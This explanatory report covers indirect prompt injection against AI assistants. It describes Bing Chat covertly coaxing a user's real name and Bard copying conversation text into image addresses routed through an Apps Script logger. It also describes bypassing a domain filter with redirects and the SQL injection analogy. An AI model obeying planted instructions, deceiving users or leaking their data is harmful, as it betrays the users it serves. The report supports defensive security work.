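# Data theft through planted instructions in documents that AI assistants read

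## How can a document give orders to an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model that answers a user's questions and, increasingly, reads the user's files and operates other software for the user. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot are examples. When an assistant reads a document, whoever wrote it has some influence over what the assistant does next. A stranger can put instructions meant for the assistant in a file, an email or a web page, and the assistant may carry them out, for example by looking up something private and sending it to the stranger. Security researchers call this way of steering a model *indirect prompt injection*, and they call the unauthorised sending of data *exfiltration*.

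The thief needs no password and no access to the victim's computer. The programmer Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub's coding assistant and Google Bard, which was attacked through a Google Doc. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. The underlying weakness is harder to fix because it comes from how language models receive text.

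### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It takes in a sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The sequence it works from is called its *context*. In an assistant, the context has several authors. The product's developer wrote the opening instructions, which set out how the assistant should behave and which tools it has. The user wrote the questions, and the model wrote the earlier replies. If the assistant has fetched a file, the context also includes the file's text, which anyone could have written.

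Developers try to keep these parts apart with *role tags*, markers in the stream that label one stretch as the developer's, another as the user's, and another as material returned by a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking: the developer's text takes priority over the user's, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, never as a command. But this ranking is only something the model has learned. The tags are more tokens in the same stream, and no separate software stops a sentence in a fetched file from having the same effect as one typed by the user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a model has no inner division between data and instructions: "there is only ever 'next token'".

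Ye and colleagues measured how well role tags tell a model where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran it on text whose style and tag disagreed, it classified text that sounded like a user's request as the user's, even when the tag marked it as tool output. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant send data out, the planted instructions succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

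The measurement requires access to a model's internals, so it covers models whose weights are public and not the closed ones that most people use. Still, it is consistent with what researchers see when they observe models' behavior. Tags change how likely a model is to follow planted instructions, sometimes by a lot, but they don't guarantee what it will do.

### From the question to the answer

Google's help page for connecting Gemini to a user's documents, mail and calendar offers some sample requests. One of them, from Google, asks Gemini to find the document from Ashley about the neighbourhood clean-up project and summarise the proposal in five bullet points. In outline, an assistant handles such a request like this:

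1. The user types the request. The assistant's software adds it to the context, below the developer's instructions.
2. The model produces some text. At this stage the text is a call for a tool, in effect "search the user's documents for Ashley's proposal", and the user may never see it.
3. Ordinary program code picks up the call, searches the user's account with the user's own permissions, and brings back the text of the document.
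4. The software adds that text to the context. **Here a stranger's words enter.** Up to this moment everything in the stream came from the developer, the user or the model; now part of it comes from Ashley, or from anyone else who could edit Ashley's file.
5. The model continues the stream, which now contains the document, and produces the summary.
6. The web page or app in which the user is chatting turns the model's output into formatted text on the screen.

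The assistant fetches material through an *extension*, a component that lets it reach outside data or services. Product names for extensions keep changing. Google (2025) announced in May of that year that its "apps" for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Calendar, Keep and Tasks were formerly called "extensions". OpenAI also uses the term "apps", and its *Apps* (2025) lists Google Drive, Microsoft's SharePoint and the code-hosting site GitHub among the services that ChatGPT can search this way. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use what it retrieves to complete actions as well as to answer questions, and it may send relevant parts of the conversation to the app.

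Ashley is presumably honest, but the user in this example has not read the document they want summarized and may not have picked it. Google advises people to describe a file by keywords instead of pasting its link, so the model reads whichever file the search returns. Email is even more exposed, because anyone who knows a person's email address can send text for that person's assistant to read. The same mailbox also holds the messages worth stealing.

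### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term *prompt injection* dates from 2022. Willison, who popularised it, used it to mean mixing trusted and untrusted text in one context. Many people have since taken it to mean only a user typing a trick into a chatbot to make it misbehave, which is *direct* prompt injection. That mostly puts the developer at risk, since their hidden instructions may leak or their product may embarrass them.

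In the indirect form, the user is the victim. Someone with no access to the assistant writes text that the assistant will later process. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate adds invisible text to a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that text as an order. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection only in this indirect sense, as instructions placed in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. This report calls such a passage a *planted instruction*.

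*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the indirect form its name in February 2023, when chatbots connected to search engines were a few weeks old. Its threat model assumes a weak attacker who cannot see the victim's conversation, has no special knowledge of the model and needs little technical skill. The attacker can only leave text where an assistant is likely to retrieve it, whether on a web page that a search will turn up, in an email to the victim, or in a snippet that the victim copies and pastes without looking closely.

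Greshake and colleagues tried this in two settings. They built their own applications by connecting OpenAI's models to mock tools (a search engine, a mailbox, an address book and a memory), which returned prepared content and touched no real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, if the user allowed it, let the chatbot read the open page. Bing Chat followed instructions that the researchers had written into pages stored on their own computer, in a part of the page that the browser does not display.

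In one test, the planted instruction was to get the user's real name without arousing suspicion, with no method specified. A researcher playing the user asked Bing Chat about the next day's weather. It answered, then asked whether the user had plans for tomorrow and what kind of work they did. On hearing that the user was a journalist, it asked what they wrote about and whether they used a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" website, with an access code that it said it had generated from the name. Following such a link could reveal the name to the site's owner. The paper suggests that a government might use this method to identify journalists or whistle-blowers by planting the instruction on pages that such people visit.

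This was a single session in which a researcher played the victim, so it is weak evidence of how many real journalists would have given in. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates because, they said, too many things vary in an open-ended chat. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little skill it took to write them. However, planted comments aimed at GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, were much less effective in larger projects.

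At the time of the Bing Chat tests, the chatbot would end a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, a text meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. The same sort of text got through when it came from a web page. Microsoft was checking what users typed but apparently not what the chatbot read from web pages. The researchers reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, and the Bing Chat demonstration was public by 1 March, when Willison (2023) linked to it and called feeding chatbots arbitrary text from untrusted sources "a huge recipe for trouble".

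### How the data gets out

To steal data, an attacker needs the assistant to follow the planted instruction and also needs an *outward channel*, a way for the assistant's output to reach a server elsewhere. A language model can only produce text, and if that text appears only on the victim's screen, the attacker learns nothing. The most common channel is an ordinary web address.

A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. The site's server interprets the part after the site's name, which can hold almost anything, such as a page number, a search term, or a customer's name. The browser sends the whole address when it asks for the page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request. If a model writes an address that points to an attacker's server and ends with a line from the user's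 email, and a program then requests that address, the line ends up in the attacker's records.

A link sends the data only if the reader clicks it, but a browser fetches images automatically when it displays a page, so that readers don't have to approve each one. The request for the image delivers the data to the attacker, so it may not matter whether anything comes back.

A chatbot's answer can contain an image because assistants format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation in which punctuation marks around a phrase turn it into a heading, bold type, a link or a picture. The model writes the marks as plain text, and the chat page converts them into the HTML that browsers display. A model can therefore cause a browser to contact a server just by writing a line of text in the right form. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's weblog, documents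 this in Microsoft's chatbot. Malicious text on a web page, such as a comment or an advertisement, led the model to write an image in Markdown, and the user's browser connected to the image's address without any action from the user. With the journalist's link, by contrast, the chatbot had to persuade its victim to open it.

Browsers have a defence that fits this case, though its designers had another problem in mind. A *content security policy* is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to control where the browser may load images, scripts, fonts and other content from. The rules form an *allow-list*, so the browser loads content only from the listed sites. *Content security policy*, a guide for web developers by Medley and West, presents it mainly as protection against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker slips program code into someone else's web page. If a site sets no rule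 for images, the browser by default loads them from anywhere.

Suppose the company behind an assistant sets a policy that the user's browser may load images only from the company's own servers. A planted instruction may still lead the model to write an image whose address points elsewhere and contains the user's data, but the browser will not request it. The browser enforces the policy regardless of what the model has written or why, which makes the policy a far stronger obstacle than a role tag, but it has gaps. The browser checks where a request is going, not what it carries, so the protection depends on which servers the policy permits. A rule about images does not cover links that the user clicks. The policy also has no effect when the assistant's own servers open web pages, as they do when a chatbot browses for a user, because those requests never pass through the user's browser.

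### The lethal trifecta

Willison's name for the whole arrangement is the *lethal trifecta*. An assistant is open to this kind of theft when it combines three things:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

OpenAI's security engineers describe much the same idea in older terms. An attacker needs a *source*, which is a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, which is a capability, such as sending information to a third party, that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances.

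The theft needs every item on the list, so removing any one prevents it. An assistant without access to private data can follow the planted instruction and still have nothing worth sending. If it reads no untrusted content, an outsider has no way to plant an instruction. If it has no outward channel, it may search the user's mail and write out what the attacker wanted, but the result stays on the user's screen. Nobody can guarantee that the model will recognise a trick, but these limits work even when it doesn't.

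Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel are not equally easy to give up, and they are less distinct in practice than on paper. Private data includes the conversation itself. In the test with the journalist, Bing Chat had no access to any files, and it extracted something the user had typed. Untrusted content is hard to exclude from an assistant whose job is to read other people's documents and emails. Removing the outward channel sacrifices less, since few people who ask for a summary of a file need pictures loaded from unknown servers. It doesn't prevent other harms, such as a planted instruction that makes the summary false, which Greshake and colleagues also showed on Bing Chat. For preventing theft, however, Willison judged in June 2026, in the posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" on the same weblog, that the outward channel was "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making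 assistants much less useful.

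## How did the Google Docs attack on Bard work?

Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, could not open its users' files or mail until Google released Bard Extensions on 19 September 2023. Pinsky (2023) announced in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* that Bard could find information in a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive, as well as in Google Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search, and combine it in one conversation. A job applicant, for example, could ask Bard to find a résumé in Drive and turn it into a short personal statement.

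Users had to choose to connect Gmail, Docs and Drive to Bard. Google promised that human reviewers would not see their content, and that Bard would not use it to show advertisements or train its model. These promises covered only Google's own conduct and did not affect whether a stranger's document could steer Bard while the user's data was in its context.

Johann Rehberger immediately began testing whether Bard would follow instructions planted in content it read. When he asked it to summarise some of his older YouTube videos that contained such instructions, it followed them. Instructions in a Google Doc worked too. He then developed the attack with the security researcher Joseph Thacker and with Kai Greshake, the first author of the paper that had named indirect prompt injection seven months earlier. According to Singh's *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*,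 they had a working demonstration less than 24 hours after the launch.

The researchers could move so fast because most of the method already existed. Rehberger had used images to get data out of Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The new part was finding a way past a defence on Bard's page that made the attack harder.

### The chain from document to thief

Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, which Rehberger published in November 2023, shows the finished attack from the victim's side and from the attacker's. It runs in this order:

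1. The attacker writes a Google Doc that contains a planted instruction. Rehberger's version posed as a notice from a legal department to everyone who read the document.
2. The victim chats with Bard about something else, then has Bard open the document. Its text joins the conversation in Bard's context.
3. Bard follows the planted instruction. It copies the first 20 words of the conversation into the web address of an image, and includes that image in its answer.
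4. The victim's browser displays the answer and requests the image. The 20 words travel with the request, as part of the address.
5. A small program at that address, written by the attacker, saves the words in a Google Doc that the attacker owns.

Rehberger described the image loading as "zero click", a security term for an attack that needs no action from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. The victim does have to bring the document into the chat, but after that doesn't have to open a link or approve a request.

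Earlier chatbots had needed only the instruction, but Bard also needed worked examples showing where the copied words should go, and Rehberger remarked that he had needed ten tries. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack*, a plain-language account of the attack on which Rehberger gave feedback, suggests this was difficult because an image address looks nothing like normal prose, and one stray space or punctuation mark can spoil it. Needing ten tries would hardly hinder an attacker, who can make all the failed attempts in a private session and use only the working version on the victim.

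### Why the content security policy blocked the image, then let it through

Rehberger's first version failed at step 4. Bard wrote the image markup as instructed, but the browser did not fetch the image because his server was not on the allow-list in the page's content security policy.

Two other researchers, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner, hit the same obstacle at about the same time. They were in Japan when Thacker messaged them about Bard Extensions, 20 minutes after the announcement. Carta tried to send out a user's mail through an image, but the image didn't load. In *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000*, Carta (2024) recalls telling Gardner that the policy had ruined everything. Gardner then read the policy's list.

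Carta's article reproduces Bard's content security policy. It allowed images from eight sources, all connected with Google, such as YouTube and the servers that hold Google's fonts and icons. Seven of the eight were wildcards, which covered every site under a domain. One of them permitted any address ending in google.com.

That left a gap because, although only Google can create an address under google.com, it lets members of the public run their own programs at such addresses. Rehberger found this in Apps Script, a Google service for writing small programs that automate documents and spreadsheets, which he likened to macros in Microsoft Office. According to Google's developer documentation, a user can publish a script as a web app with its own address, such as a page for booking appointments with a support team. The script receives any information that a visitor's browser includes in that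 address, and it can run with its owner's permissions.

Rehberger wrote a script called the "Bard Logger" that copied everything it received, including stolen text, into a Google Doc. At first he thought Google would make visitors sign in before they could reach the script, but he found a setting that removed this requirement. The image address in Bard's answer was now a Google address, so the browser loaded it.

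The browser had enforced the policy correctly both times. The mistake was in the list, which was based on the assumption that any program running on a Google-owned domain could be trusted.

Carta and Gardner found a different weakness in the same list. Some of the servers that Google rents to cloud customers get addresses under another of the permitted domains, and Gardner set one up. But Bard replied that it could not help with any request that mentioned the domain. Carta concluded that a filter was checking for the domain's name. Gardner knew that Google's main website could redirect a browser to other addresses, so they went through it, disguised the name, and got the data out. Thacker later told them that he, Rehberger and Greshake had found the same problem through Google Docs. Carta says the two groups had not shared their findings with each other, although Thacker knew both.

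Other companies have since made the same mistake with Google's domains. In January 2026 Willison described a leak in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Its policy allowed images from the domain that hosts Google Docs. Google Forms, a tool for online questionnaires, also runs on that domain and stores data that arrives inside a web address. A planted instruction in one email got the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

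Second Thoughts concludes from the Bard case that the more parts a system has, the more small loopholes an attacker can combine. The attack did need several loopholes. But the policy also added complexity, and it made the theft harder than it would have been in a simpler system without it. It blocked the simple form of the attack, and for a while Carta believed there was no way past it.

### What leaked

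In Rehberger's demonstration, the attack sent the victim's earlier prompts, from the start of the conversation with Bard, to the owner of the logging script.

Even twenty words can reveal valuable information. Second Thoughts gives the example of an employee in a company's acquisitions department who starts a chat by telling Bard which firm the company is about to bid for, and later asks for advice on pricing. The first ten words would tell a thief enough to buy the target's shares before the news came out. The attacker also chooses how many words to steal. Rehberger pointed out that a planted instruction could have the model summarise the earlier conversation and send the summary.

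Google's servers correctly sent the conversation to the victim's browser, which then sent part of it on. The servers did not mix up the two accounts, and the attacker never entered the victim's account. To read the stolen text, the attacker only had to open a document in their own account.

Bard did have a flaw of the other kind that year, which Carta describes in the same article. Thacker had found it earlier in the summer, in the feature that let users upload a picture for Bard to describe. Google's servers stored each upload under an identifier but did not check whether the person supplying the identifier had uploaded the picture. With the right identifier, a second user could have Bard describe the first user's picture and read out any text in it. The researchers took the identifier from their own test account, so they did not show how an outsider would get someone else's. Still, this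 was a failure to keep accounts separate, and it had a conventional fix, which is to check permissions before opening the file.

The Google Docs attack worked even though no permission check was missing and each permission was reasonable on its own. The victim was allowed to read the conversation, the browser was allowed to contact a Google address, and the script's owner was allowed to write in their own document.

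Rehberger's demonstration also did not take anything from Gmail, or from any Drive file other than the attacker's own. Text from other Drive files could have been at risk if Bard had already quoted it in the chat. Carta and Gardner did get Bard to fetch the latest email in an inbox and send out its text, but the researchers typed the request printed in Carta's article into Bard themselves. Their test showed that email text could be sent out through an image, while Rehberger's showed that Bard could be made to follow instructions in a document. An attacker could plausibly combine the two by sharing a document that makes Bard fetch the victim's email and send it out, but neither account describes anyone doing this.

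### How the document would have reached a victim

Rehberger acted as both attacker and victim in his demonstration. He wrote the document, brought it into his own chat, and read the result in his own log. This proved that each step worked on Google's live product, but it did not show how an attacker would get another user's Bard to read the document.

He suggested "force-sharing". A Google Docs user can share a document with someone without asking first, so an attacker might share one with a victim and wait for Bard to find it during a search. Embrace the Red presents this only as a hypothetical. Singh's later summary of the attack begins with a victim using Bard on a shared document, and Willison's, in *Hacking Google Bard*, also describes a document "shared with the user". Readers of either later summary could easily think the researchers had tested delivery to another person.

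Forced sharing would work only if Bard retrieved the attacker's document while answering a question about something else. An attacker could make this more likely by naming the document after a subject the victim was working on, a tactic the security company HiddenLayer later described to SC Media when discussing Gemini. Nobody published a figure for how often Bard would have retrieved such a document in 2023.

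The attack could also have worked without forced sharing. People often open documents from clients, applicants and strangers, and busy people are likely to give long ones to an assistant. An attacker who sent a report the victim was expecting would have had a good chance of getting it into the chat.

### Disclosure and repair

Rehberger reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, the day Google launched the extensions, through the company's Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. On 19 October he asked for an update because he wanted to demonstrate the attack at Ekoparty, a security conference. Google told him that it had fixed the flaw and that he could go ahead. The exact date of the fix is not public, but it took a month at most.

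When the account came out in November, Willison called it the first reported prompt injection attack on Bard's new access to personal documents. The following March, Google (2024) listed it among the discoveries from a hacking event for its language-model products. The event brought in 35 reports and paid out more than $87,000. Google evidently thought that leaking mail through a chatbot was serious, because it paid Carta and Gardner $20,000 for their version, plus a prize of $1,337 for the event's third "coolest" bug. By comparison, they received $1,000 and a $5,000 prize for a flaw that let them tie up part of Google's cloud service for more than a minute with one request.

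It is less certain how Google fixed the problem. Rehberger checked Bard after the fix and found its content security policy unchanged. Bard's answers could still display images. He inferred that Google had added some filtering to stop the model from putting data into an image's address, but said the details were not yet clear. *New Important Instructions* (Rehberger, 2023), his slides for a talk that December, marks Bard as fixed but does not describe the fix.

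Willison wanted to know how the repair worked and how well it would stand up to variations on the attack. Carta's experience gives some reason to worry about filters that check the wording of an address. When Carta and Gardner were testing Bard, it was already refusing requests that named a particular domain, and they got past the refusal by writing the address differently. An attacker needs to find only one form of the address that such a filter misses. Carta does not say whether Google had the filter from the start or added it after an early report, so the episode may have no bearing on the final repair.

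The fix also applied to only one product. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) lists four other Google products in which he reported a leak through images, including the research assistant NotebookLM.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) states that Gemini does not display images from external addresses at all and removes links it identifies as suspicious from its answers. Google did not define "external", so it is unclear whether the term covers the address in Rehberger's attack, which belonged to Google.

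### The other Google Docs flaw of 2023

A few months before the Bard attack, Rehberger reported a different problem that also involved Google Docs and planted instructions. The two are easy to confuse, and Google responded to them in opposite ways.

The earlier problem was in a Google Docs writing feature, then in public testing, that could summarise a document or rewrite a selected passage. Embrace the Red's *Google Docs AI Features* shows a document with an instruction hidden in its text. When a user asked for a summary, the feature instead produced a false malware warning with a phone number to call. Rehberger reported this on 22 June 2023, and Google closed the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

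The technology site Tom's Hardware repeated the test with Rehberger's sample document, a short biography of Albert Einstein, and with instructions of its own. Its article *Google Docs AI Open to Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the results were erratic, and that the same instruction in the same document could fail as often as it worked. Once, the feature printed the scam message and then advised against calling the number. In another test, a planted instruction led it to rename Einstein after the actor Yahoo Serious, who had played him in a film, and to move his birth to the 1970s. Even with no planted instruction, the feature added that Einstein had loved ice cream all his life, a detail not in the document. A user therefore could not have told from an odd result alone whether someone had tampered with the text.

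Google defended its decision to Tom's Hardware. A spokesperson said that the feature produced plain text that "can't send data outside of a given Google Document", and that it therefore could not harm a user's security. This was not data theft, because although the feature read untrusted text and might have had access to private text, it had no way to send that text out, and Rehberger did not claim to have found one. Google's conclusion that the feature could not harm a user's security is harder to accept, because someone who calls the number in a false warning and gives a scammer their card details has been harmed, even though the software sent no data.

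In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger classifies the Bard attack as a loss of confidentiality, because private information reached an outsider, and the flaw in the writing feature as a loss of integrity, because an outsider altered what the user was told. He wrote in December 2024 that the writing flaw was still unresolved, a year and a half after he reported it.

In 2023 Google had classed a summary taken over by hidden text as intended behaviour, but by 2025 it was building classifiers to detect such takeovers. In one example from its 2025 account of Gemini's defences, a user asks Gemini, inside Google Docs, to summarise a file that contains suspicious content. Gemini withholds the summary and displays a security notice.

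## Is this the same flaw as SQL injection?

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases that programmers know how to prevent. The two attacks have the same cause, so in 2022 it was natural to hope that the same fix would work for both.

### How SQL injection works

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. When someone signs in to a website, the site's program typically sends the database a line of SQL that requests that person's record. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, explains the attack with the textbook example, a lookup by username. The programmer writes most of the command in advance and leaves a gap for the name:

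`select * from users where username = '...'`

This query returns every record in the `users` table whose username matches the text between the quotation marks. If a visitor types "maria", the program inserts that text between the marks and sends the query to the database, which returns Maria's record.

Suppose another visitor types a quotation mark, a semicolon, and then the command `drop table users`. The program pastes this in as before. The visitor's quotation mark closes the one the programmer opened, so the database reads the username as empty. The semicolon ends that command, and the database reads the rest as a second command, which deletes the whole table. A visitor who wants to steal data can instead add a condition that is true of every record, and the database will return everyone's records.

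The database worked as designed. It received a single line of text, with nothing to show which characters came from the programmer and which from the visitor.

The same parts appear in the attack on Bard and in David C's example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text instructing a recruiter's model to approve it.

| | Username lookup | CV screening | Bard and the Google Doc |
|---|---|---|---|
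| Trusted template | The programmer's SQL | The instruction to score the CV | Google's instructions and the user's request |
| Untrusted value | Whatever the visitor types | The candidate's CV | The attacker's document |
| Joining | The program pastes the name into the command | The software adds the CV to the context | The extension adds the document to the context |
| Execution | The database runs the combined line | The model continues the combined text | The model continues the combined text |
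| Result | The table disappears | The model approves the candidate | The conversation ends up in an image address |

In the notation of *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the application computes *F*(*p* || *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the data, and the two bars mean that the prompt and data are joined end to end. The expression does not limit what *d* may contain. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, called joining trusted and untrusted text in this way "the original sin of AI engineering".

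### Who found it and who named it

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples of an attack on GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day.

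The security company Preamble had found the flaw earlier. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, got an acknowledgement within half an hour, and kept it private until 22 September. McHugh recalls in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) that the Preamble team called it "command injection". Willison has since stressed that he named the flaw but did not discover it. He now thinks the name was a poor choice because people who have never heard of SQL injection guess wrong about what it means.

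### Hostile text that waits

In the username example, the attacker types the hostile text and sets it off in the same visit. With a planted document, the attacker leaves the text somewhere and the victim sets it off later. SQL injection also has a delayed form, called *stored* or *second-order* injection. *Second-order SQLi* explains that the program first saves a visitor's text harmlessly, then, while handling a different request, fetches it from its own database and pastes it into a new command. The mistake is common among developers who know about SQL injection, because they are less careful with text from their own database than with text as it arrives. GitLab's advisory describes this "safe write, unsafe read" pattern in the membership software Admidio.

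*Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, a 2023 warning by David C, describes a close equivalent for language models. In its hypothetical example, a bank lets customers put questions to an AI assistant. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an instruction planted in the reference field. When the customer later asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads through the transactions, reaches the instruction and sends the customer's money to the attacker. No bank had reported such a theft, but it would not require any fault in how the bank stores its records. Google Docs likewise stored Rehberger's document correctly. The harm began when Bard read it, during the victim's session and with the victim's permissions.

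Stored SQL injection is easier to track down, though. It can happen only where a program builds a command from saved text, and a developer can search the code for those places and fix each one. An assistant adds everything it reads to its context, so the same risk arises with every document, email or web page it opens.

### Why parameterised queries work

One way to stop SQL injection is to clean the input, for example by *escaping* it, which means marking each quotation mark in a visitor's text so that the database treats it as an ordinary character. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance for developers, strongly discourages relying on escaping. *SeQLean* (2026), which describes a tool for proving facts about SQL queries by machine, gives one reason. Escaping quotation marks protects a gap meant for text but not one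 meant for a number, which has no quotation marks around it.

The cure that OWASP recommends is the *parameterised query*. It works like this:

1. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the value will go: `select * from users where username = ?`
2. The database analyses the grammar of the command. It is a single lookup in a single table, which compares the username column with one value still to come. From here on, that structure is fixed.
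3. The program supplies the value separately.
4. The database compares the value with the stored usernames. If the value contains quotation marks, semicolons or whole SQL commands, the database looks for a user with exactly that string as a name, and presumably finds nobody.

The database never has to judge whether the text is hostile. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) draws a general lesson from SQL injection and cross-site scripting, a related attack on web pages: "detection lost and structure won." A structural defense can also be proved correct. *SeQLean* has a machine-checked proof, for one example query, that the value a visitor supplies can narrow the set of names returned but never widen it, whatever that value is and whatever the database contains.

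Parameterised queries have limits. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so those names need an allow-list. Parameterised queries also protect only the programs that use them. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a *Secure by Design Alert* after attackers exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product, affecting thousands of organisations. The agencies complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the flaw two decades after it became widely known. David C, by contrast, writes that such attacks on websites peaked around 2010 and are now rare, though only after a decade of compromises and data leaks.

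### What became of "parameterised prompts"

In the post where he named prompt injection, Willison hoped OpenAI would offer something similar. A developer would send instructions in one field and data in another, and the model would treat the two differently. He said he had no idea how feasible this was.

A reader, Niel Thiart, pointed out that one of OpenAI's models already accepted instructions and input as separate fields. That model was still vulnerable through the input field. Separate fields in the programming interface achieve little if the model then processes their contents together. Goodside suggested another form of escaping, which was to put the untrusted text in quotation marks, as programmers do with text in code. This had the same weakness as other escaping, and Brian Mastenbrook soon found a way around it.

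Four days after naming the flaw, Willison (2022) was much more pessimistic in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*. He knew how to prevent SQL injection, but could not see how to prove that any defence against prompt injection was complete, and each new version of a model might undo defences that worked on the last. He quoted the programmer glyph, who argued that SQL injection is a syntax mistake that correcting the syntax removes, whereas a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. In April 2023, Willison added a note to his original post saying that parameterised prompts looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) advised companies not yet using prompt-driven models to wait for a secure one.

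A model has no equivalent of step 2, where the database fixes the structure of the command. Its fixed weights don't determine which parts of a given context are orders, and it computes each next token from all the text so far, including the document. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in text marked as data, but it doesn't rule out the possibility. Willison holds defences to the standard that databases meet. In his 2025 talk, he argued that if protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, thieves would have emptied people's bank accounts decades ago.

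Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to prove that no amount of training could close the gap completely. Their argument starts from a guessing game. Take a piece of the model's internal activity, and suppose that an ideal observer has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

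*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how far apart the two kinds of activity are. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible observer is still wrong 5% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if there is no overlap at all.

Some overlap is certain at the model's input, where a common word such as "write" becomes the same list of numbers whether it came from the developer or an attacker. Deeper in the model, those numbers come to reflect the surrounding text, including any role tags, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. The assumption is reasonable for the models in which Ye and colleagues measured confusion between role tags and writing style, but it might not hold for future models.

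The theorem also concerns a slightly different failing, which is that a model of this kind can't be guaranteed to make the same decision, such as whether to call a tool, on two inputs that have the same meaning but different encodings. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would be consistent in this sense but still vulnerable. So the result is a good reason to distrust guarantees that rest on the model alone, but it doesn't show that an attacker can steal data through every possible model.

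### The "inherently confusable deputy"

In a December 2025 article, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection "dangerous" because it may lead developers to expect a fix equivalent to the parameterised query. They may wait for one, or buy a product that claims to be one, and meanwhile give their models unrestricted access to other systems.

David C's 2023 post for the National Cyber Security Centre contrasted SQL injection, which the profession understands and sees less often, with prompt injection, which "may simply be an inherent issue" with language models. ThreatDown covered the warning under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, which the post doesn't support. David C still finds the comparison useful as history. The 2025 article predicts that if companies build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection,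 a wave of breaches may follow like the one that SQL injection caused.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the analogy understates the newer attack, because SQL injection mostly affects a database, while a planted instruction can make the assistant use any of its tools. This slightly overstates the difference, since SQL injection sometimes lets an attacker run programs on the database server, as David C notes. The paper also warns that the analogy encourages people to expect a sufficiently accurate classifier to solve the problem. The history of SQL injection doesn't support that expectation, since programmers learned to prevent those attacks without classifying anything. McHugh uses the analogy to describe attacks but calls it a poor guide to stopping them.

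David C instead proposes an older idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*, which is a program that someone without its privileges tricks into using them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article that tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

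Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to keep them apart. His solution was the *capability*, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without permission to use the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

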